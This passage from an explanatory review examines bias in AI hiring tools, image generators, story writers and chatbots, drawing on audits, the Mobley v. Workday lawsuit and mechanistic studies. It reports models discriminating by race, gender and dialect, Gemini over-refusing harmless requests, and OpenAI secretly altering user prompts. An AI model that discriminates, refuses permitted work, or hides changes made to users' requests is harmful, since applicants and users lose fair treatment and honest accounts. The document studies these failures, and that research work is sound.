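In an invented example with two coordinates, race lies along the first, which averages 6 for white names and 2 for Black names, so the midpoint is 4. If the same résumé gives (7, 3) under a white name and (1, 3) under a Black one, the correction changes both to (4, 3), and the model has no basis for treating them differently. The researchers do the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero, as Bolukbasi's team did, left one family of models unable to give valid answers.

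They tested the correction on four open models, and it reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the clue to race was a college. Without the correction, models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The race direction came from texts unrelated to colleges, so it seems to capture something more general than names.

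Gonen and Goldberg showed that word vectors can keep most of their bias while looking neutral on the measure used to correct them. Karvonen and Marks partly avoid that problem because they judge success by interview decisions on real résumés, which they didn't use to find the directions. But they tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

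The correction had little effect on the models' other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Access is a larger obstacle. An employer can edit the activations of an open model, but only the developer can edit those of a commercial model rented over the internet. The method also can't repair a résumé that already reflects unequal treatment, such as a biased reference, and it removes the information about race that Kleinberg and colleagues would use to correct for that treatment.

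### People who follow a biased recommendation

Most employers have a person check the software's choices. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. To test whether reviewers correct a biased system, they recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Attentive participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

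The recommendations were simulated. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which the three embedding models from the 2024 study had preferred white candidates, and they also reversed those rates. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | Chance that participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
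| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favouring other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias, whichever direction it ran. When the bias was extreme, they resisted it only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. Those who took an implicit association test beforehand seemed to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but the separate comparisons behind that figure weren't statistically significant.

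The participants weren't professional recruiters, and because they were choosing between equally good candidates, they could follow the advice without picking a worse one. A recruiter might resist more if the software recommended someone plainly worse. But close decisions are common in hiring, and the experiment shows that human review can pass on a system's bias in those cases. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that developers and lawmakers must share responsibility with users.

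The study didn't test whether people kept the preference once the recommendations stopped. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for changes in people's own judgement in experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, and the effect was significantly larger than when they interacted with other people. The researchers attribute this to the systems' tendency to amplify bias and to how people perceive AI. The experiments were general tests of perception and judgement, so the size of the effect among recruiters is unknown.

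Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, draw on such findings to argue that bias grows with each generation of models through a feedback loop, in which biased recommendations shape hiring and the resulting records train the next model. Each step is plausible, but nobody has followed the whole loop in real hiring, and the newer models in Gao's audit don't show a growing preference for white names. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are more concerned with covert bias, for example against a dialect, which an audit that changes only names would miss.

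### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest legal test of hiring software concerns products that researchers have not been able to audit in this way. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruiting software. Mobley and three later plaintiffs rely mainly on disparate impact, so they don't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

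Judge Rita Lin has since rejected several attempts to narrow the case. Early in 2026, she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. Her ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims under California law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable too. Lin also allowed a disability claim that treats gaps for medical leave as a proxy for illness. But she dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and the theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. In July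 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse a nationwide class action that could cover millions of applicants, and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that its customers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because it doesn't measure how often each group of employers rejected applicants. The hearing is on 9 March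 2027.

The argument that customers make the hiring decisions is legally important, but the University of Washington experiment gives reason to doubt that a human decision removes the software's influence. Showing that influence in this case would require records of each applicant's score and what the employer then did. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the company had to hand over doesn't include it.

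The suit has so far made little of this evidence public. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests secret (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied, even though Workday tells the public that it does such testing. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to demand the data from them, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

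Workday did have to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a disparity, but they don't show how the software scored anyone. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the ruling gives companies a reason to keep other tests private. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias tests so that the results stay privileged.

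## Generated images and stories: which world should they depict?

An image prompt often has no single correct result, whereas hiring software can be wrong about whether a person would do a job well. For the prompt "a photo of a CEO", a man and a woman are both acceptable results. Bias appears only across many pictures, when the share of women differs from what it should be, and people disagree about what that share is.

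### Possible targets for one prompt

Developers could aim to match the share of women in the training pictures, in one country's labour statistics or in the world's population. They could also show every group equally often, or try to guess what the user wants.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that women are 15 of every 100 chief executives in the training pictures and 30 of every 100 in a country's labour statistics. The table shows how many women a generator would draw above or below each standard.

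| Women per 100 pictures | Compared with training pictures (15) | Compared with labour statistics (30) | Compared with equal shares (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | −15 | −35 |
| 30 | +15 | 0 | −20 |
| 50 | +35 | +20 | 0 |

Whichever row the developers choose, an auditor who uses one of the other standards will find a bias.

Matching the world's population gives almost the same result as equal shares for gender, but not for race. About six in ten people live in Asia, so a generator that matched the world's population would draw mostly Asian chief executives, even for a user in Brazil. With equal shares, each racial group would get 25 per cent of the pictures if the developers recognised four groups and 10 per cent if they recognised ten.

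The argument for matching labour statistics is that pictures should give an accurate idea of who does a job. But someone has to pick the country and the year, and the figures may reflect past exclusion. The argument for showing groups in equal shares is that pictures also influence who people think belongs in a job. But equal shares can conceal a real inequality. For example, pictures in which half the directors are women would not suit a magazine article about the shortage of women on company boards. Knowing the user's purpose would settle which shares to show for that article, but prompts seldom state a purpose.

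People also judge a generator by very few pictures. A generator that matched the labour statistics exactly would make 30 per cent of its chief executives women. If it drew each picture independently, about one user in four would still see a set of four pictures containing only men (0.7⁴, or 24 per cent). That chance would be 52 per cent if 15 per cent of the chief executives were women, and 6 per cent if 50 per cent were.

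### What 13 image generators drew

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 13 commercial generators in July and August 2025. Contreras gave each generator one prompt for each of 75 jobs, describing a person at work without hinting at gender. A language model judged whether each of the 965 resulting pictures showed a man. It agreed with a human rater on 96.4 per cent of a sample of 140 pictures.

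| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce | Men in the global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Neutral | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Female-dominated | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, but the figures support this only for male-dominated jobs. In female-dominated jobs, the pictures showed a slightly higher share of men than the US workforce has, which weakens the stereotype. (Contreras writes that the share was lower, but the paper's averages show it was higher.) That difference was small enough to be chance. The largest gap was in neutral jobs. The generators overrepresented men in all three groups, so the averages fit a general tendency to draw men better than an exaggeration of stereotypes.

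Individual generators behaved very differently. The next table gives the percentage of men in each one's pictures.

| | Female-dominated jobs | Neutral jobs | Male-dominated jobs | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 17% | 50% | 81% | – |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 38% | 44% | 64% | 49% |
| Titan v2 (Amazon) | 20% | 60% | 75% | 48% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 4% | 40% | 96% | 47% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 16% | 44% | 96% | 52% |
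| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 88% | 96% | 67% |
| Recraft V3 (Recraft) | 24% | 96% | 100% | 73% |

Gen-4 depicted nearly equal numbers of men and women overall, yet it exaggerated the stereotypes more than any other generator. An auditor who counted only the totals would have found little wrong.

Which generator looks best also depends on the target. Nova Canvas came first on Contreras's fairness score, which rewards equal shares. But the share of men it drew was 17 percentage points below the US workforce figure in male-dominated jobs and about 20 points above it in female-dominated ones. Titan was closer to the workforce figures, but it refused nine of the 25 prompts for male-dominated jobs, mostly ones about people in authority.

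Each percentage for a single generator and type of job rests on at most 25 pictures, so Gen-4's 4 per cent represents one man. The workforce figures came from four language models that Contreras asked to look up official statistics. Contreras also works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing software. The large differences between generators are still good evidence that developers' decisions matter, although the test can't show which ones.

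### Did the generators exaggerate their training data?

To find out whether a generator amplifies the bias in its training data, researchers need to compare its output with that data rather than with the workforce. In 2017 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for software that labels existing pictures. Women were the cooks in 67 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, but the trained software labelled the cook a woman in 84 per cent of cases. As with the system that always guessed "man" for engineers, training for accuracy favours the more common answer when a picture leaves the gender unclear.

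Biderman and colleagues cite a later study, by Hall and colleagues in 2022, which found this amplification mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the system was supposed to label. For example, software that recognises women more easily than it recognises cooking can treat the presence of a woman as a clue that an image shows cooking.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, a picture generator whose training data was public. For each occupation, the researchers compared newly generated pictures with the training pictures whose captions mentioned that occupation. The generator initially seemed to amplify gender bias by 12.57 per cent on average, but the researchers traced much of this to differences between the captions and the prompts. Captions often indicate a person's gender, while the prompts in such tests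 usually leave it out.

Differences in captions can make an image generator seem to amplify bias. In an invented example, 80 of 100 training pictures of mechanics show men and 20 show women. People tend to mention what they find unusual, so 15 of the pictures of women are captioned "female mechanic". The other 85 pictures are captioned just "mechanic", and 94 per cent of them show men. A generator that learned this perfectly would draw men 94 per cent of the time for the prompt "a mechanic". It would seem to have added 14 percentage points of bias compared with the full set of training pictures, even though it matched the pictures captioned "mechanic" exactly.

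Users would see 94 per cent men either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding more pictures of women captioned "female mechanic" might hardly change the results for "a mechanic", so developers would also need to change the captions.

### Choosing a share in advance

Even a developer who has settled on a target can't reliably train a generator to meet it, because nobody knows what share of the people in the training pictures would need to be women. Biderman and colleagues describe this open problem.

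This is difficult partly because researchers have mostly measured bias in finished models. Developers can use small training runs to forecast how well a large model will predict its training data, but they have no comparable way to forecast its bias. Each stage of training may strengthen, keep or weaken the biases from earlier stages. A growing share of training data also comes from other models, and Biderman and colleagues say researchers still need to learn whether this makes bias stronger or only harder to detect.

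They want developers to study how a bias forms during training so they can change the mix of data before the bias becomes fixed. They accept that quick repairs are often necessary in the meantime.

### Words added to the prompt

In 2022, OpenAI made one such repair to DALL-E 2 by secretly adding words to some prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. Users found the hidden words by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying its text. Some of the signs read "black" or "female".

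This method can reach a chosen share without any retraining. Let q be the share of women that the generator draws for the original prompt, and a the share of prompts to which the system adds "female". If the generator always follows the added word, the new share of women is

a + (1 − a) × q

In the chief executive example, q is 0.15. Adding "female" to 18 per cent of prompts would raise the share of women to 30 per cent, and adding the word to 41 per cent would raise the share to half. A prompt for a nurse might need the word "male" instead. This method avoids the training problem, but the company would still have to measure q and choose a target for every job.

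The added words didn't change the generator's associations, so anyone who used it without them would get the same kinds of pictures as before. The secrecy is a separate problem, because a user who got varied pictures of chief executives couldn't tell whether the variety reflected the training data, the workforce or a decision by OpenAI.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got results that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. A US presidential order later cited the episode.

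In a company blog post that month, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained what had gone wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world may not want to see only one ethnicity when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog. The company had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said people who specify a group, or a historical or cultural setting, should get what they asked for.

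On this account, Google had picked a target that was reasonable for some prompts and applied it to others where it didn't fit. "A CEO" leaves race and gender open, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles both without mentioning either. A rule that checks only whether the prompt contains a word for race would treat the two prompts the same way. The system has to work out what the setting implies, which is not always clear. A request for "a medieval doctor", for example, might come from a historian or a fantasy game designer.

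The failure was also unusually easy to see, because most people know roughly what German soldiers looked like and could spot the error in a single picture. It takes many pictures to notice that 96 of every 100 electricians a generator draws are men.

### Missing female animals

Developers can also leave gender out, which is easier in a story than in a picture. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested this with talking animals. They gave six language models the opening of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop, and asked for up to three more sentences. The prompt did not specify the animal's gender. The researchers collected 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the main character.

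The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) provided two human standards to compare the models with. It counted more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books, and it asked some 1,300 people to complete nearly the same story. The last column below leaves out characters without a gender.

| | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of characters with a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
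| Children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 68% |
| People completing the story | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |

Across the six models, 2.2 per cent of the animals were female. Finkley and colleagues report that people were six times as likely to create a female character, but the human participants had only the river version of the story. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female and 31.6 per cent were male. For this version, people were about five times as likely as the models to make the animal female, and they also made it male more often.

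The researchers suspect that developers teach models to use neutral language to guard against gender bias, and argue that this has nearly erased female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), senior researcher Melanie Walsh concedes that "we can only poke at [the models] from the outside".

The results for cats support the argument. People made cats female more often than any other animal, at 16.3 per cent. In the river stories, the models left 89 per cent of cats without a gender, while people left 53 per cent. Neutral language therefore replaced many characters who might have been female.

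Comparing the models suggests the opposite. OLMo used the most neutral language and had the second-highest share of female characters. GPT-5.1 used much less neutral language than the older GPT-4o, but the extra gendered characters were male, and the share of female characters fell. Reducing neutral language would therefore not be enough to bring female characters back. The models also strongly tend to make a character male when they give it a gender, and neutral language makes that tendency less noticeable.

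Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made the workers in OLMo 3 7B's stories much more likely to be women. Finkley and colleagues had expected developers to pay attention to stories about people at work and overlook animals. The low share of female animals in the same model's stories is consistent with this expectation, although the two studies used different prompts.

Finkley and colleagues want models to distribute genders more evenly instead of avoiding them. This equal-shares target would depart from the popular books, in which about two thirds of the animals are male. The choice of target depends on whether a developer wants to imitate existing children's literature or improve on it.

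Even with equal numbers, the stories could still describe characters differently. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, found that a model's children's stories included 55.26 per cent more details about appearance when it was told the hero was a girl rather than a boy.

### Stereotypes in ten languages

Most of these tests look for a bias the researchers chose in advance. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) instead looked for whatever associations appeared in stories written by AI models. The team, mostly from the AI-testing company Giskard, gave 23 models one fact about a main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. The models made up everything else. The researchers used 79 facts and 36 situations in ten languages, producing about 650,000 stories.

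Three language models then extracted a profile of each character, and the researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. They measured this with a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with fact A who have trait B / share of all characters who have trait B

If 4 per cent of all characters worked in finance but 12 per cent of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The team kept the 1,580 associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were unlikely to be due to chance.

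This method compares a model's stories about one group with its stories about everyone. Its target is no difference between the two, so it flags any dependence between traits, including obvious ones such as old people being retired. To separate those from stereotypes, the researchers asked 247 people in Britain to rate how harmful each association was, and classed it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

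All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model linked non-binary people with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests that they come from similar training data or methods.

More capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a standard test in which a model answers questions that invite a stereotype. A model can evidently avoid stereotypes when answering questions and still reproduce them when inventing characters. There is nothing wrong with one Jewish banker in one story, so the pattern becomes visible only when someone counts characters across thousands of stories.

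The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. In about half of cases, a model produced a harmful association in only one or two of the ten languages. English stories tended to depict Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models associated with developing countries. An audit conducted only in English would miss many of these stereotypes. The British raters, about 90 per cent of whom were white, may also have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise, so the counts are probably too low.

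The researchers tried two instructions as a remedy. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, while forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations. Asking for diversity may change who appears in the stories without changing which traits appear together, and the harmful associations consist of those combinations of traits.

The models also rated how harmful the associations were. They rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than the human raters did, and stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration status as less harmful. Fairness research has concentrated on gender, so developers may have trained models to notice the stereotypes that researchers already test for. A developer who used one model to check another's stories would probably miss the stereotypes that both models underrate.

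### Advice that depended on nationality

Google faced new complaints in August 2026, this time about text. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery about AI Overviews, the answers Google generates above its search results. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", they got advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about Indians.

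The story spread in France after a comedian compared two nationalities. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that the answer for an Italian mentioned charm and lively conversation, the answer for a Briton suggested making a cup of tea, and the answer for an Algerian included police numbers and a question about whether the user felt in danger.

The target is much easier to choose here than for a picture of a chief executive. Nationality is no reason to call the police, so the answer should be the same for every nationality. In one reply that met this standard, a user who was alone with a Haitian was told that nationality made no difference.

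The French technology site Next tried similar prompts on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones and described Romani people as dangerous. These tests were informal, and each prompt would have to be repeated many times to show how large and stable the differences were. But anyone could run the comparison by changing one word, which made the bias hard to deny.

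Google agreed on 20 August that the results were wrong. By 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context. Such a fast change suggests that Google altered how the feature handles these searches rather than retraining the model. If so, the associations are probably still in the model, as they were after OpenAI's repair of DALL-E 2.

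## Chatbots that reject open prejudice but penalise dialect

Chatbots that have gone through post-training, which changes the model itself, usually refuse to agree that a racial group is lazy or violent. But several studies have found that these models judge people more harshly when a text implies their race without stating it, for example through dialect. Researchers call this covert bias.

### What raters can correct

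Post-training usually begins with example answers that people have written. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score a new answer. They then adjust the chatbot's internal numbers so its answers get higher predicted scores.

Suppose human raters compare two answers to a prompt asking what Black people are like. One lists insults and the other declines to generalise. The raters choose the second, and training makes such answers more likely. Now suppose the prompt is a message in African American English, followed by a question about whether the writer would make a good manager, and the chatbot answers "probably not". A rater who sees only this answer can't tell that the same message in Standard American English would have got a "yes". The bias is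 visible only when the two answers are compared. Raters don't make that comparison, so training doesn't penalise the bias, and any association the model learned from web text can remain.

Earlier and later stages of development can add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research showing that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove much African American English from pre-training text. The dialect makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major collections. Reward models also tend to give text in the dialect lower scores, which can steer a chatbot away from it.

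### Judging a speaker by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provided the first large demonstration in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. *Nature* published the final version as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and describe the speaker.

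They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The dialect has its own grammar, and "be" here marks something that happens regularly. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various next words. For a word x, the score is

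score(x) = average over pairs of log [P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the first text and 1 per cent after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means dialect makes no difference. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

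The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The models also linked the dialect to less prestigious work. They associated Standard American English most strongly with jobs such as professor, economist and psychologist, and African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment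 for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used Standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models penalised any dialect or any departure from standard grammar, and found that neither explained the results. A single dialect feature, such as "finna" for something about to happen, was enough to trigger the stereotypes.

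The paper describes these covert stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The data on people come from surveys, beginning at Princeton in 1933, in which students openly chose adjectives for a named group, so they are not directly comparable with a model's hidden associations. People can also be harsher when they judge a voice. In a 2022 experiment that the paper cites, listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy, and saw him as more criminal, when he used African American English.

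The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what the ratings had changed. They averaged the favourability of each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | African Americans named | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.05 | −1.03 |

The gap between the columns grew from 0.93 to 2.08, but only because the open stereotypes improved while the covert ones hardly changed. On this evidence, post-training concealed the bias without strengthening it. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings. Larger models in the study also had less open prejudice and more covert prejudice than smaller ones, even though they processed the dialect better.

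### Favoured by name, marked down for dialect

The pattern persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Social scientists and companies use such models to label large numbers of texts. Törnberg asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text sounded professional or its subject seemed hireable, and collected more than 4 million answers.

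One experiment used 211 short biographies that differed only in the person's first name. The other used short introductions and messages, each written in both African American English and standard English. Every model was less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, by an average of 77 percentage points (−0.774). With a gap of that size, a model that called 90 of 100 standard English texts professional would call about 13 of them professional in African American English.

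Some of that gap may reflect how people use the word "professional", since many employers expect standard English in formal writing. But that doesn't explain how the models judged the writers themselves. Sixteen of the 19 models rated users of the dialect as less intelligent, by 18 points on average, and all 19 rated them as less hireable, by 31 points.

With names, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, and people with Arab names by 8 points. But the same models tended to rate people with Black names lower on self-discipline, by 6 points, and 18 of the 19 rated them as more aggressive. The difference in aggression averaged about 1 point and was statistically significant in only one model.

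Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that auditors can easily see. Anyone can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" and notice a lower score for hiring, and researchers have published such tests for years. Few people rewrite a text in another dialect to see what changes. Developers may therefore have corrected one well-known bias so strongly that it reversed, and left the others alone. The résumé audits in which newer chatbots slightly favoured Black names fit this account. An auditor who tested only names and hiring would find a model that favours minorities and might not test anything else.

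The hypothesis is untested, because testing it would require comparing the same models before and after post-training. Nearly all of the 4 million answers concern names, whereas the "professional" result rests on 15 pairs of invented introductions. The gap is so large, and appears in so many models, that more texts would probably change its size but not its direction.

Naming a group doesn't always make a model correct its bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate Hofmann's paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the prompt named the dialect, the ratings became more unequal. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about racial groups and names but not about the names of dialects.

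The ratings also became more unequal when the model rated both versions of a tweet together. This matters for hiring, where software often ranks applicants against each other. Requesting two sets of ratings may imply that they should differ, and since the tweets mean the same thing, dialect is the only basis for a difference. The researchers then trained Llama to give both versions the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but didn't reliably do so when it rated them side by side.

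Dialect can also change what a chatbot tells its user. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and almost never when the request was in African American English. Answers to requests in dialect were also more negative about their subjects. The researchers think safety training makes models respond to explicit words for identity. But their dialect prompt also asked for help and the plain standard prompt did not, so the wording may explain some of the difference between the two prompts' results.

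### How post-training changed Llama 3

Meta publishes versions of Llama 3 from before and after post-training, so they can be compared more cleanly than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used the two versions to study stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and unpleasant things. They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds.

With an explicit prompt, the model states how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". With an implicit prompt, the model pairs the same words, much as people do in the association test. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and on the implicit prompts it should pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

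| Llama 3 70B | Before post-training | After post-training | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated one bias and strengthened the other. To find out why, the researchers looked at how the model processes the word "black", using a technique called activation patching. It copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another:

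1. Give the model a question with a blank in it: does the blank refer to race or to colour? Record the probability of each answer.
2. Run the model on an implicit prompt and save the internal numbers, or activations, that it computes for "black" or "white".
3. Ask the question again, but replace the activations for the blank with the saved ones.
4. See which answer has become more probable.

The researchers calculated a score by subtracting the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "color". If patching raises "color" by 0.10 and lowers "race" by 0.09, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the model was treating the word more as a colour than as a race, and a negative score means the reverse. They did this in the smaller Llama 3 8B and averaged the scores over its layers.

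| Words in the implicit prompt | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "Black" and "white", marked as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.04 | −0.35 |

Before post-training, the model leaned slightly towards race in every case. Afterwards, it treated the bare words almost exactly as it treated colours, but linked the names strongly with race. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's learned caution about race applies only when it recognises that race is involved. Processing "black" as a colour does not trigger that caution.

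They tested this by strengthening the model's representation of race. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

The team then trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white got an answer about race. When this training changed only the early layers, biased pairings fell to 42.3 per cent, slightly below an even split, and agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. The share of replies without a clear answer rose only from 0.7 to 3.7 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent when the training changed the later layers or all of them.

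These experiments show that awareness of race affects the pairings, but they give weaker support to the rest of the explanation. The 8B model agreed with 61.1 per cent of explicit stereotypes even after post-training, so it lacked much of the caution that race should trigger under the theory. The 70B model had that caution, but the researchers did not run the patching and repair experiments on it.

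The remedy is the opposite of the one Karvonen and Marks used in hiring, where they removed information about race from the model's activations. Both approaches can make sense. A recruiter wants an applicant's name to have no effect on the decision, so the model does better without information about race. But when a question might be about race, the model may need to recognise that before it can avoid a stereotype.

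### Whether a colour word reveals prejudice

A simpler reading of Sun's results is that post-training made the model better at understanding the task. In a list of words without context, "black" often means the colour, and many English phrases, such as "black mark" and "white lie", use black for bad and white for good. Many revolvers are also black. A model could pair the words this way without associating Black people with crime.

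The team's own figures support this reading. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the 70B model made the negative pairing 93.6 per cent of the time, about as often as it did with the bare words. With names typical of Black and white Americans, the figure was 38.5 per cent, so the model linked the negative words more often with the white names.

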